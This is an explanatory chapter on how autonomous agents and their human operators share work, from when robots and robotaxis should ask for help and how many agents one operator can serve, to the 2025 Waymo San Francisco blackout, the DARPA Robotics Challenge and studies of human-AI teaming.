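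Operators also make mistakes. If one crossing in a hundred still goes wrong after the operator answers, asking prevents only three minutes of expected harm, and the break-even wait falls to four minutes.

The agent's values for these quantities may be wrong. If it is confident but mistaken, its *p* is too low and it won't ask for help, which is roughly what happened with Waymo's school-bus software in autumn 2025. Waiting often harms other people, such as the drivers stuck behind a stopped taxi, so a company can easily set *w* too low.

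The rule also makes agents more likely to act alone when operators are busiest, because help takes longer to arrive. That is reasonable for a problem like a shiny floor. But a car should not pass a loading school bus however long the wait for an operator, so some actions need a fixed limit that the calculation can't override.

### Learning how much help to ask for

An agent can also choose among several kinds of help, some of which take more of a person's time. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes planning software that learns from people's responses which kind to choose. The paper's main example has four levels of autonomy.

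| Level | What the person does | What the agent can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action manually | How the person handles it |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action before it starts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches, and takes over if necessary | An override, or no response |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No human feedback |

For each situation, the software chooses both an action and a level. It looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for using the person's help, so it applies the asking rule to a whole journey instead of one decision. It must predict how the person will respond, such as how often she will approve crossing a particular road. It starts with a rough estimate and updates it after every response.

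Basich and colleagues define the system's competence as the level of autonomy that would be most efficient if the agent could predict the person's responses perfectly. This is usually the highest level the person allows, but not always. If a supervisor would override the robot at every other crossing, asking her first may be more efficient.

An agent that raises its own level of autonomy could be dangerous, so designers specify at the start which levels it may use in each situation. The agent must get a person's permission before trying a level outside that set. Basich and colleagues call this safeguard gated exploration.

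They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a delivery robot crossed a campus with busy roads and coloured doors. The colours meant different things in different buildings, and the robot could learn only from people's responses which doors it was allowed to open. On its first journey, it requested approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions. By the 100th it requested none, and by the 150th it did 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5 per cent to a person. It needed about 275 responses to learn this. When the start and destination changed on every journey, the robot needed about 450 journeys and 375 responses to choose the best level almost everywhere on the campus.

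In the second simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could ask for approval before pulling out. Once there, it could no longer stop safely to wait for an answer, so the designers at first allowed only supervised driving or human control. After fewer than 60 responses, the car had learned the best level of autonomy for almost 90 per cent of situations, and it eventually passed the obstacle unsupervised.

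These results show that an agent can quickly stop asking unnecessary questions about situations it meets repeatedly. The method helps less with unexpected events, because nobody has given feedback on them. In the campus test with a fixed route, the robot never learned the best level for about a tenth of situations, mostly ones it rarely or never met.

The method also assumes that people respond consistently. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open "push" doors but not "pull" doors, and can't tell them apart. Its supervisor's sensible approvals and refusals would look random to the robot. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, adds a way for the agent to notice such patterns and start using details it had been ignoring.

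Even a consistent supervisor can misjudge what the robot can do. The robot learns to keep asking for help if she underestimates it, and to stop asking if she approves carelessly.

### Predicting when a person will step in

Users of software agents can intervene without waiting for the agent to ask, so some researchers try to predict when they will. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 400 sessions in which 20 people each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent. The researchers set half of the tasks, and the participants chose the other half. Participants could pause the agent, take some steps themselves and let it resume.

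People stepped in to correct mistakes, to break the agent out of a loop, or to operate parts of a page that it couldn't, such as drop-down menus. They also stepped in to state preferences they hadn't mentioned. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might think of the brand only when the agent was about to choose the wrong one.

Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups by style. "Hands-off" users almost never intervened, while "hands-on" users intervened often. "Collaborative" users made short corrections, usually early, and returned control to the agent. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

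The researchers trained language models to predict whether the user would intervene, given the session so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 per cent (meaning percentage points). The untrained models were very poor, with one right on only 23.9 per cent of steps. The best trained model was right on 85.3 per cent. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would have scored the same, because users left about six steps in seven alone.

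A second, more informative measure scores models from 0 to 1 on predicting the exact step at which the user intervened, and deducts points for earlier false alarms. The best of the specially trained models scored 0.303, compared with 0.151 for asking at every step. Claude 4 Sonnet, an older commercial model without special training, scored 0.293. Predicting the moment was therefore hard for every model tested, and special training gave little advantage over a good general model.

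Guo and colleagues then built a web agent that asked for input only when the predictor expected an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than earlier users had rated the version without the predictor. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the older version, so some of the difference may come from the change in raters.

A model trained on past interventions learns when people do intervene, which may not be when they should. A user with approval fatigue intervenes less, and an agent that adapts to her will give her fewer chances to catch a mistake. Designers can use the model's predictions to remove pointless questions, but they should decide separately which actions always need a person's approval.

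Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users approve less and interrupt more. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose with experience from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The figures don't show how many mistakes users missed.

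Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were quite different from people's most common reasons for interrupting.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
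| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent can easily detect a missing password but may not detect missing technical context. The largest group of interruptions therefore includes cases where the agent probably had no reason to ask for help. Claude classified the reasons for the interruptions, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have been stopping at the right moments.

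### How many agents one person can serve

A single user can usually answer her own agent's questions. A company with many agents wants each operator to serve as many as possible. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. *Fan-out* is the number of similar robots one person can serve, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

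fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If the hospital robot can work alone for 11 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is (11 + 1) / 1 = 12. By this measure, the operator in the basement could be given 12 robots.

Interaction time has to include the time an operator needs to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, estimated that taking manual control of a drone occupied the pilot for about 38 seconds, including five seconds to regain awareness. Each drone needed some kind of attention about every 263 seconds. The researchers used these estimates to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for their experiment.

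People often manage fewer robots than a simple calculation predicts. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood developed a way to measure how many robots a person can manage. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the results of their tests with simulated robots levelled off at about eight robots, with diminishing returns from adding more. Olsen and Wood expected the limit to depend heavily on the task.

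The formula can also mislead because a longer neglect time often makes the interaction longer. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. If reading the result and replying takes another 45 seconds, one person could serve two such agents. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes. For a 45-minute turn with the same reply time, the formula would give a fan-out of 61, but checking that much work would take far longer than 45 seconds.

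Fan-out also assumes that agents ask for help one at a time. The dozen hospital robots would fill the operator's entire shift, so if two called at once, one would have to wait and she would have no spare time to catch up. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning manual tasks would occupy a shared operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of her time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait.

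Companies can reduce waiting by pooling their operators. Suppose requests arrive at random, take 30 seconds on average, and keep operators busy 90 per cent of the time. By standard queueing formulas, with one operator, an agent would wait four and a half minutes on average. With a pool of 70 equally busy operators, it would wait little more than a second, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. Call centres use one such formula, Erlang C, to decide how many staff they need, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes its use for remote driving.

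The calculation depends on the requests being independent. A car that needs help with roadworks in Phoenix doesn't make another car in Los Angeles more likely to need it. Some variation in demand is predictable, and *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) suggests sharing operators between time zones to cover busy hours. But a blackout or an earthquake affects every car in the area at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* considers such an emergency in a future where all American cars drive themselves. There would be 147,000 requests for remote drivers, but staffing based on normal demand would supply only 19,072.

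Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how many remote operators a driverless fleet needs to be reliable and safe. They later retitled the paper *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*. A company can plan for small batches of requests, such as those from five cars held up by the same accident, but paying hundreds of people to wait for a rare disaster would be very expensive.

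### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and some of the cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote assistance to confirm that it should go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that has asked waits until someone answers. Operators normally answer promptly, but on this occasion the requests came faster than they could answer them.

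*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this sequence.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signal failures appear, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
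| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
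| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The same car could make several of these stops, so some news reports and official summaries were wrong to describe more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis. Waymo also says the total includes some ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

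The cars could therefore usually cross, and the worst delays came from waiting for confirmation. In the asking rule, *t* had risen sharply, but the cars kept asking and waiting. Waymo said it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. With hundreds of cars, a check that had made each crossing slightly safer could make traffic worse across the whole city.

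The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks this is an undercount, because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which raised emergency calls by about 40 per cent.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services became overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These callers knew which cars were blocking ambulances and fire engines, so Waymo was losing the information it most needed to decide which cars to help first.

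Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The timing of the city's reports supports an earlier suspension. Ending new rides does not take the cars off the road, since each must still drive to a parking place or depot, possibly through more dark junctions. But at noon Waymo could not have known how long the blackout would last, and suspending service for every small power cut would strand passengers for little benefit.

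Before Waymo explained the backlog, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the advice they received. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of operators would by itself. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to free one car before her answer to another was any use. Answering the oldest request first would not account for this. Waymo's explanation confirms the backlog but doesn't show how well its system sorted the requests.

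### The arithmetic of a backlog

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a queue can form. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The other numbers here are assumptions:

- Every assistant is free to help San Francisco, and none is needed elsewhere.
- Each request takes 30 seconds.
- The blackout affects 1,000 cars, and each asks for help every five minutes.

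One assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so 70 can answer 8,400. The 1,000 cars each make 12 requests an hour, or 12,000 in total. The backlog therefore grows by 3,600 requests an hour, or one every second. On a normal day, the same assistants could answer almost three requests an hour from every car in the fleet.

The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't make new requests. Suppose each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs to ask again. The queue then settles at about 700 cars driving, 70 getting help and 230 waiting, with an average wait of about 1.6 minutes. If each request takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, about 580 cars are waiting at any time and the average wait is more than eight minutes, which can be enough to block traffic across a city.

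Real requests may well take longer in a blackout, when junctions are crowded and police officers are directing traffic by hand. The calculation also leaves out the jams that waiting cars cause, and these jams create more confusing scenes and more requests. It uses staffing figures from two months after the blackout, so it does not reconstruct that night.

To keep up with 12,000 requests an hour, Waymo would need 100 assistants instead of 70. Seventy would be enough if the cars made 30 per cent fewer requests. Reducing requests is likely to be easier, because extra assistants need training and certification and have to be available within minutes.

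### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need fewer confirmations to cross dark junctions. One decision by the company replaces thousands of nearly identical answers. This creates a new risk, because a wrong setting affects every car in the region, unlike an operator's wrong answer to one car. Someone also has to remove the mark when the power returns, and cars still need to request help at junctions that are unusual for other reasons.

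Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company could add assistants to match demand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representatives would not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Without that number, the city can't calculate how large an event Waymo could handle.

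KQED also describes a state law that, from July 2026, requires driverless-car companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. This should get urgent information to the company sooner, but the person who answers may still be unable to move the car. The San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move the car.

Smith wants a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition, one that excludes a car simply pausing in a traffic lane. A long queue would do much less harm if cars waited by the kerb, because *w* would be small. But a car in the middle of a junction may have no safe way to reach the kerb, so it would have to ask for help before entering.

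The blackout changes do not cover every event that affects many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to the state to ask for standards on major events and emergencies. He also cited reports that the manual override for emergency workers had not worked as designed.

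Waymo paused service in the city again on 18 November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A blackout mark would not help with deep water, and an alert that counts only questions about traffic signals would not detect the problem. An alert based on the total number of cars waiting would cover both events and let the company stop sending out more cars before it knew the cause.

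## How team-player designs have performed in tests and in use

As a precaution, Waymo's cars checked with a person about dark traffic signals, and during the San Francisco blackout these requests contributed to blocked streets. A feature that looks sensible by itself can do harm in a complete system, so the argument for team-player designs has to be judged by how people and machines perform together.

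The best-documented trial took place at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest the US defence research agency ran to encourage the development of robots that could work in disaster areas. It involved the IHMC team, whose robot picked up the hose. IHMC is the Florida research institute where Johnson and several colleagues developed coactive design.

### IHMC in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

*DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the final report from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's team, lists the team's placing in each round.

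| Round | What the robots had to do | IHMC's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual round, 2013 | Walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car, all in simulation | First of 26 teams |
| Trials, 2013 | Eight separate tasks with real robots | Second |
| Finals, 2015 | Eight tasks in a row within an hour | Second of 23 teams |

In the virtual round, every team operated the same simulated two-legged robot, Atlas. IHMC scored 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so fewer falls do not explain IHMC's higher score.

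Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to recovering well from problems. Over the five hose runs, the operator used 50 scripts, and only half ran without his intervention. He paused scripts about nine times per run to check the robot's progress, and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, and he recovered each time by retrying, adjusting something or using another method. In one driving run, the car left the road on a sharp bend and had to back away from a building. The jolt had moved the robot, so its automatic method of selecting reverse no longer worked. The operator could see what had gone wrong and had another way to put the car into reverse.

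Mistakes had worse consequences on the real robot. In the trials, the team forgot to stand it up before making it walk, and a weak knee gave way. On the first day of the finals it fell twice and scored seven points out of eight. It first fell while stepping down from some cinder blocks. The operator normally made the robot lean forward and stand taller for steps like that, but the team had not realised that this one needed it. The robot fell again on the stairs, when the team was short of time and the robot was already moving erratically. A programming bug contributed to the second fall. The next day the team deliberately went slowly, finished all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and won a million dollars.

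Four people worked in the control room, but only one operated the robot. A co-pilot read from a checklist the team had built from its mistakes in practice, and stepped in when the operator was about to make an error. The other two planned the run. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition says its data on the co-pilot showed that this arrangement can prevent many failures. The result therefore came partly from teamwork between people.

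### How much credit the method deserves

The contest was not an experiment, because teams were not randomly assigned to use coactive design. The fairest comparison is among the seven teams that used a real Atlas robot in the finals, and IHMC scored highest of those.

Comparing robots of the same type matters because body shape made a large difference. Boston Engineering (2022), the company DARPA chose to lead an outside evaluation, found that robots able to stand or roll on a stable base took four of the top five places, with IHMC's robot the only exception. Robots with such a base fell in 2.4 per cent of their attempts to move around the course, compared with 10.3 per cent for robots that always had to balance.

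But IHMC also wrote its own walking and balancing software, and worked hard on it because the operator could not help with balance. The team practised several times a day in the last weeks before the finals. Either the software or the practice could explain much of IHMC's lead over the other Atlas teams. The equal number of falls in the virtual round suggests that walking was not the whole explanation, at least in simulation.

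Luck also affected IHMC's placing. IHMC estimated that its robot succeeded at each task more than four times in five. If the chance of success was exactly 80 per cent for each of eight independent tasks, the robot would complete all eight in only about 17 per cent of runs (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). At 90 per cent per task, it would do so in about 43 per cent. Each team had only two runs, so slightly better or worse luck could have moved IHMC several places up or down.

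The outside evaluators found that a team's success did not depend on how much autonomy its robot had. They rated each team on its training and its "technique" and used these ratings to predict its score. Their predictions were within one point 71 per cent of the time, while the teams' predictions about themselves were right 45 per cent of the time. These results support good interaction design less strongly than they appear to, because the technique rating included the stability of the robot itself.

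One of their results bears more directly on coactive design. Of the interface features they compared, only simulation before execution was linked to a statistically significant difference in performance. This feature shows the operator a planned movement on a virtual robot before the real one makes it, as IHMC did with its colour-changing arm. Among the well-trained teams, those with this feature were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks. Among teams rated highly for technique, those with it completed more tasks but also had more incidents. The result is a promising lead for designers, but it is far from proof because the study compared several features across about 20 teams.

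IHMC's rivals had reached similar designs in other ways. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected teams' own accounts of the finals in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that the top Atlas teams divided the work in much the same way. The operator pointed out objects, the robot planned its steps and kept its balance, and the operator could correct the steps. According to The Robot Report, the third-placed team, Tartan Rescue, used a method similar to IHMC's. The contest is therefore stronger evidence for this division of work than for the procedure IHMC used to design it.

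### Operator errors and rescues

Atkeson and colleagues were on a rival team, WPI-CMU, which entered the contest believing that robots were the main difficulty and left believing it was the operators, who were responsible for much of the good performance and many of the failures. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. A well-designed interface had not prevented these errors, and time pressure probably made them more likely.

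The WPI-CMU team put more of its effort into surviving errors. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe software that detected signs of a coming failure, stopped the robot and let a remote operator step in. For example, when the robot began to push itself over while using a drill, the software froze it and the operator manually returned it to a balanced position. In this design, the machine stops in a safe state and starts the correction process without waiting for the operator to notice the problem.

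WPI-CMU did not finish in the top three, partly because it avoided rushing, and it completed its first run only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. But its robot never fell in the finals. Atkeson's group judged that, of the teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU and Tartan Rescue would have got through both days without people physically rescuing the robot. A disaster agency could reasonably prefer WPI-CMU's slower robot, because in a building too dangerous for people to enter, IHMC's mission would have ended when its robot fell on the first day.

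The finals were also a mild test of unexpected events. The teams knew most of the tasks beforehand and practised on copies of the course, but even small differences caused trouble. The winning team, KAIST, had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Tartan Rescue apparently lost contact with its robot during the driving task, when it was scheduled to have a full connection, and the robot crashed the car. Atkeson's group thought the robot could easily have stopped by itself if it had been programmed to do so when the connection failed.

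### Plays and automatic rescue

Other successes are narrower, but some come from controlled studies. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research relevant to the US Air Force, reports that plays reduce operators' workload. It cites work by Miller and colleagues in which plays did so even in conditions they were not designed for. This is some evidence that plays can help when nobody has foreseen the event, though a lower workload does not guarantee a better outcome.

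The review also compares adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level of automation during a task, with adaptive automation, in which the system changes it. In the few studies that compare the two, adaptable automation generally led to better task performance and lower workload. But very busy operators may have no time to change the level, and an unexpected event is likely to make them busy.

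US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving several lives. The system fits Bainbridge's advice to use a reliable automatic response when there is no time for a human one. According to one review, however, it could make pilots complacent.

### Pilots and the Airbus A320

Automation that has a lot of authority but gives operators weak feedback can surprise them, as it did on the Airbus A320. During the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods collected A320 pilots' accounts of these "automation surprises", then observed pilots flying complete missions in a simulator. Earlier research had mostly covered aircraft whose automation did less on its own.

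Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, report the simulator study of mode awareness, which is a pilot's knowledge of what the automation is doing now and will do next. Pilots still lost mode awareness on this more advanced aircraft, and the automation still surprised them. The newer design also created more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the aircraft's systems were more tightly connected, so a change to one could alter what another did.

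Pilots who press the wrong button have a recent action to reconsider, but when the automation changes its own behaviour, nothing they have just done prompts them to check it. Sarter and Woods therefore treated the problem as a breakdown in coordination between pilots and automation instead of blaming the pilots. Their studies support the view that the automation was a poor team player, but they did not test whether a better one would fix the problem, because they did not compare the A320 with a version that communicated better.

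### When partial automation isn't enough

A popular way to keep people involved is to automate only part of a task. The National Academies found that intermediate levels of automation improve people's awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome out-of-the-loop problems.

One reason is that people use the time automation frees to do other work. An operator who has to approve a robot's route every ten minutes will do something else between approvals. A clearer display doesn't solve this because, according to the review, transparency helps only once the person is looking at the machine. The review calls for ways to detect unusual events and quickly rebuild the operator's understanding.

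IHMC's operator could let the robot walk across open ground by itself and then place its steps himself on rubble. Some defenders of teamwork would argue that this flexibility makes coactive design different from choosing a level of automation. It probably helped him, but he also worked with only one robot, for an hour at most, with no other tasks and three colleagues beside him, so he was hardly ever out of the loop. His success is therefore weak evidence of how a remote operator would perform when called by one of a dozen robots in a corridor he has never seen.

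### Software outages

Companies that run large websites automate much of their upkeep, using programs to restart failed services, share traffic between computers and install updates. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examined what happens when these programs are involved in an incident.

Nash searched the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports, for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "self-healing". The search produced 459 reports, and the final set contained 189. Nash coded automation's role in each incident. It sometimes detected the problem, helped to solve it, contributed to it or got in the way of the repair. People had to intervene in 75 per cent of the incidents (about 142).

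The figure suggests that once an outage is serious enough to report, automation usually cannot finish the repair alone, so a company that automates its operations still needs people who know how to fix them. It doesn't mean that automation fails three times out of four, because the collection leaves out most of automation's successes. Nobody is likely to write a public report about a program that restarts a crashed service within a second. The collection also leaves out many failures that companies kept private.

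Nash recommends the ten challenges from Klein's group as a guide to better tools. The study did not compare tools that meet those challenges with tools that don't, so it can't show whether better team players would have lowered the 75 per cent figure.

### Human-AI combinations

Many more experiments have studied AI that advises people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

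When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The people who were better at the task were presumably also better at judging when to trust the AI.

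Most of the experiments used decision-making tasks, which generally showed losses. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, had better results.

These results apply only partly to operating an agent. In a typical experiment, a person sees one case, reads the AI's suggestion and gives an answer. The case does not change while they think, and they have not spent the previous hours on something else. An operator may first have to find out what the agent has already done, and even the right answer may come too late. The experiments leave out these difficulties, so they probably make human help look easier than it is.

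In another respect, these results are too pessimistic. They compare the human-AI combination with the AI working alone, but in an unexpected event the agent may have no acceptable way to continue alone. The case of the flooded taxi is closer to the bird-photograph task than to the hotel-review task, provided that the operator is better than the taxi at judging the water.

The pattern also suggests that people should not have to confirm routine actions that an agent performs better than they do. Anthropic's test of permission prompts fits this, since human reviewers would have added almost nothing to its automatic checker. This will apply to more of agents' work as they improve. Exceptions are hard to recognise, however, because an agent that is better on average can still be much worse in a critical case.

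### Displays that create work

Among the reasons researchers have proposed for why good principles do not reliably produce good results is that displays meant to help an operator also demand attention. IHMC's operator had to align a virtual hose with the real one, and over the five virtual runs he moved it 34 times after first placing it. The adjustments were worthwhile because an uncorrected error could have ruined a run, but each took time.

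Boston Engineering describes less helpful cases. One team's screen showed distances as blocks and vertical bars that outside observers found hard to match to real objects. In another run, a virtual valve stayed on the display after the robot had moved on to other tasks. This only annoyed the operators, who knew the course thoroughly, but it could seriously mislead someone in an unfamiliar building. When the connection was poor, some robots reached for a valve using an outdated picture and closed their hands beside it.

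Operators want conflicting things from an interface. Atkeson and colleagues report that they wanted to control the robot at many levels of detail and switch between them quickly. But they also recommend showing as little information and as few options as possible, and suggest that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. A reasonable compromise is to keep the detailed controls available but hidden until the operator needs them, though this works only if the operator has practised finding them.

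### Writing requirements that engineers can use

Another explanation is that the advice doesn't reach the people who build and buy the machines. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* found that managers and engineers on military projects were generally unfamiliar with the research and had no systematic way to apply it. For instance, people asked for "transparency" without knowing what a system must do to provide it.

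The MITRE researchers summarised 39 papers, sorted the advice into ten themes and rewrote it as requirements. Each requirement includes its purpose, so that engineers can preserve that purpose when they adapt the wording. One general requirement is that people must be able to enter information that the software's calculations did not originally include. For a fuel-planning tool, this becomes a requirement that a commander must be able to enter what he knows about the troops' speed, given their casualties and the weight of their supplies. A tester can check this specific version by entering a slower speed and seeing whether the fuel estimate changes.

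The MITRE paper's proposal addresses a real problem, but the paper reports no measurements of how any system built from it performed. Such measurements are also still missing for the joint activity design heuristics from Ohio State and for the STARS satellite interface.

Requirements are also harder to write for machines that learn. The National Academies explain that the usual methods assume software that behaves the same way every time. A learned system may fail on data only slightly different from its training data, leaving people with work that nobody planned for. Jalaeian's group warned that such a system often cannot detect that it has misunderstood a scene, so a designer cannot simply require it to report the error.

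Performance can also decline after a system enters service because conditions change and no longer match its training data. The review recommends regular checks for this, dedicated staff to maintain AI systems, and a shared record in which users report strange behaviour. These measures could help the company decide which emergencies to prepare operators for, although they would not warn an operator during one.

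### Testing people and machines past their limits

Many tests leave out the situations in which an operator matters most. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions. The system was unusable in clinics in Thailand because of local conditions that the developers discovered only there. The National Academies' review found too little guidance on testing people and AI together at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do.

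Measuring only whether the team succeeds can also hide a weakness. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical team made up of a drone that finds survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot that pulls them out and a medic who treats them. Suppose the drone reports survivors in a poor order, but the medic notices and sends the robot to the worst injured first. Everyone lives and the test records a success, even though a busier medic might not have had time to notice the drone's mistake.

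Wojton and colleagues want testers to measure how the members of a human-machine team work together as well as what they achieve, including how accurate each member's picture of the situation is, how work passes between them and whether one steps in when another has difficulty. They offer no evidence yet that systems tested with their framework perform better. The National Academies consider a related method promising, in which testers deliberately disturb a simulated mission and record how the people and machines interact before, during and after the disturbance.

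Before the virtual round, IHMC's operators practised informally with a heavier hose connector, a lower table, a stiffer valve and steeper hills than they expected. The team's record of recoveries is consistent with this practice having helped, but there was no comparable team without it to serve as a control. After the contest, IHMC sometimes gave new features to an untrained operator, who was likely to use them in ways the developers had not thought of.

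More direct evidence comes from nursing. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten historical patient cases. They tested three forms of AI support for recognising an approaching emergency, and chose cases on which the AI did well, moderately and badly. With every form of support, participants did better than usual when the AI was most correct and worse than usual when it was most misleading. Testing only typical cases would have shown mainly the benefit.

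That result shows that such tests can reveal a danger, but a designer still has to remove it. A robotaxi company could start by testing operators on recorded school-bus stops, including some where the car misread the signals and some where a lorry hid the stop arms. It could run the tests late in a shift, with a second car already waiting for an answer.
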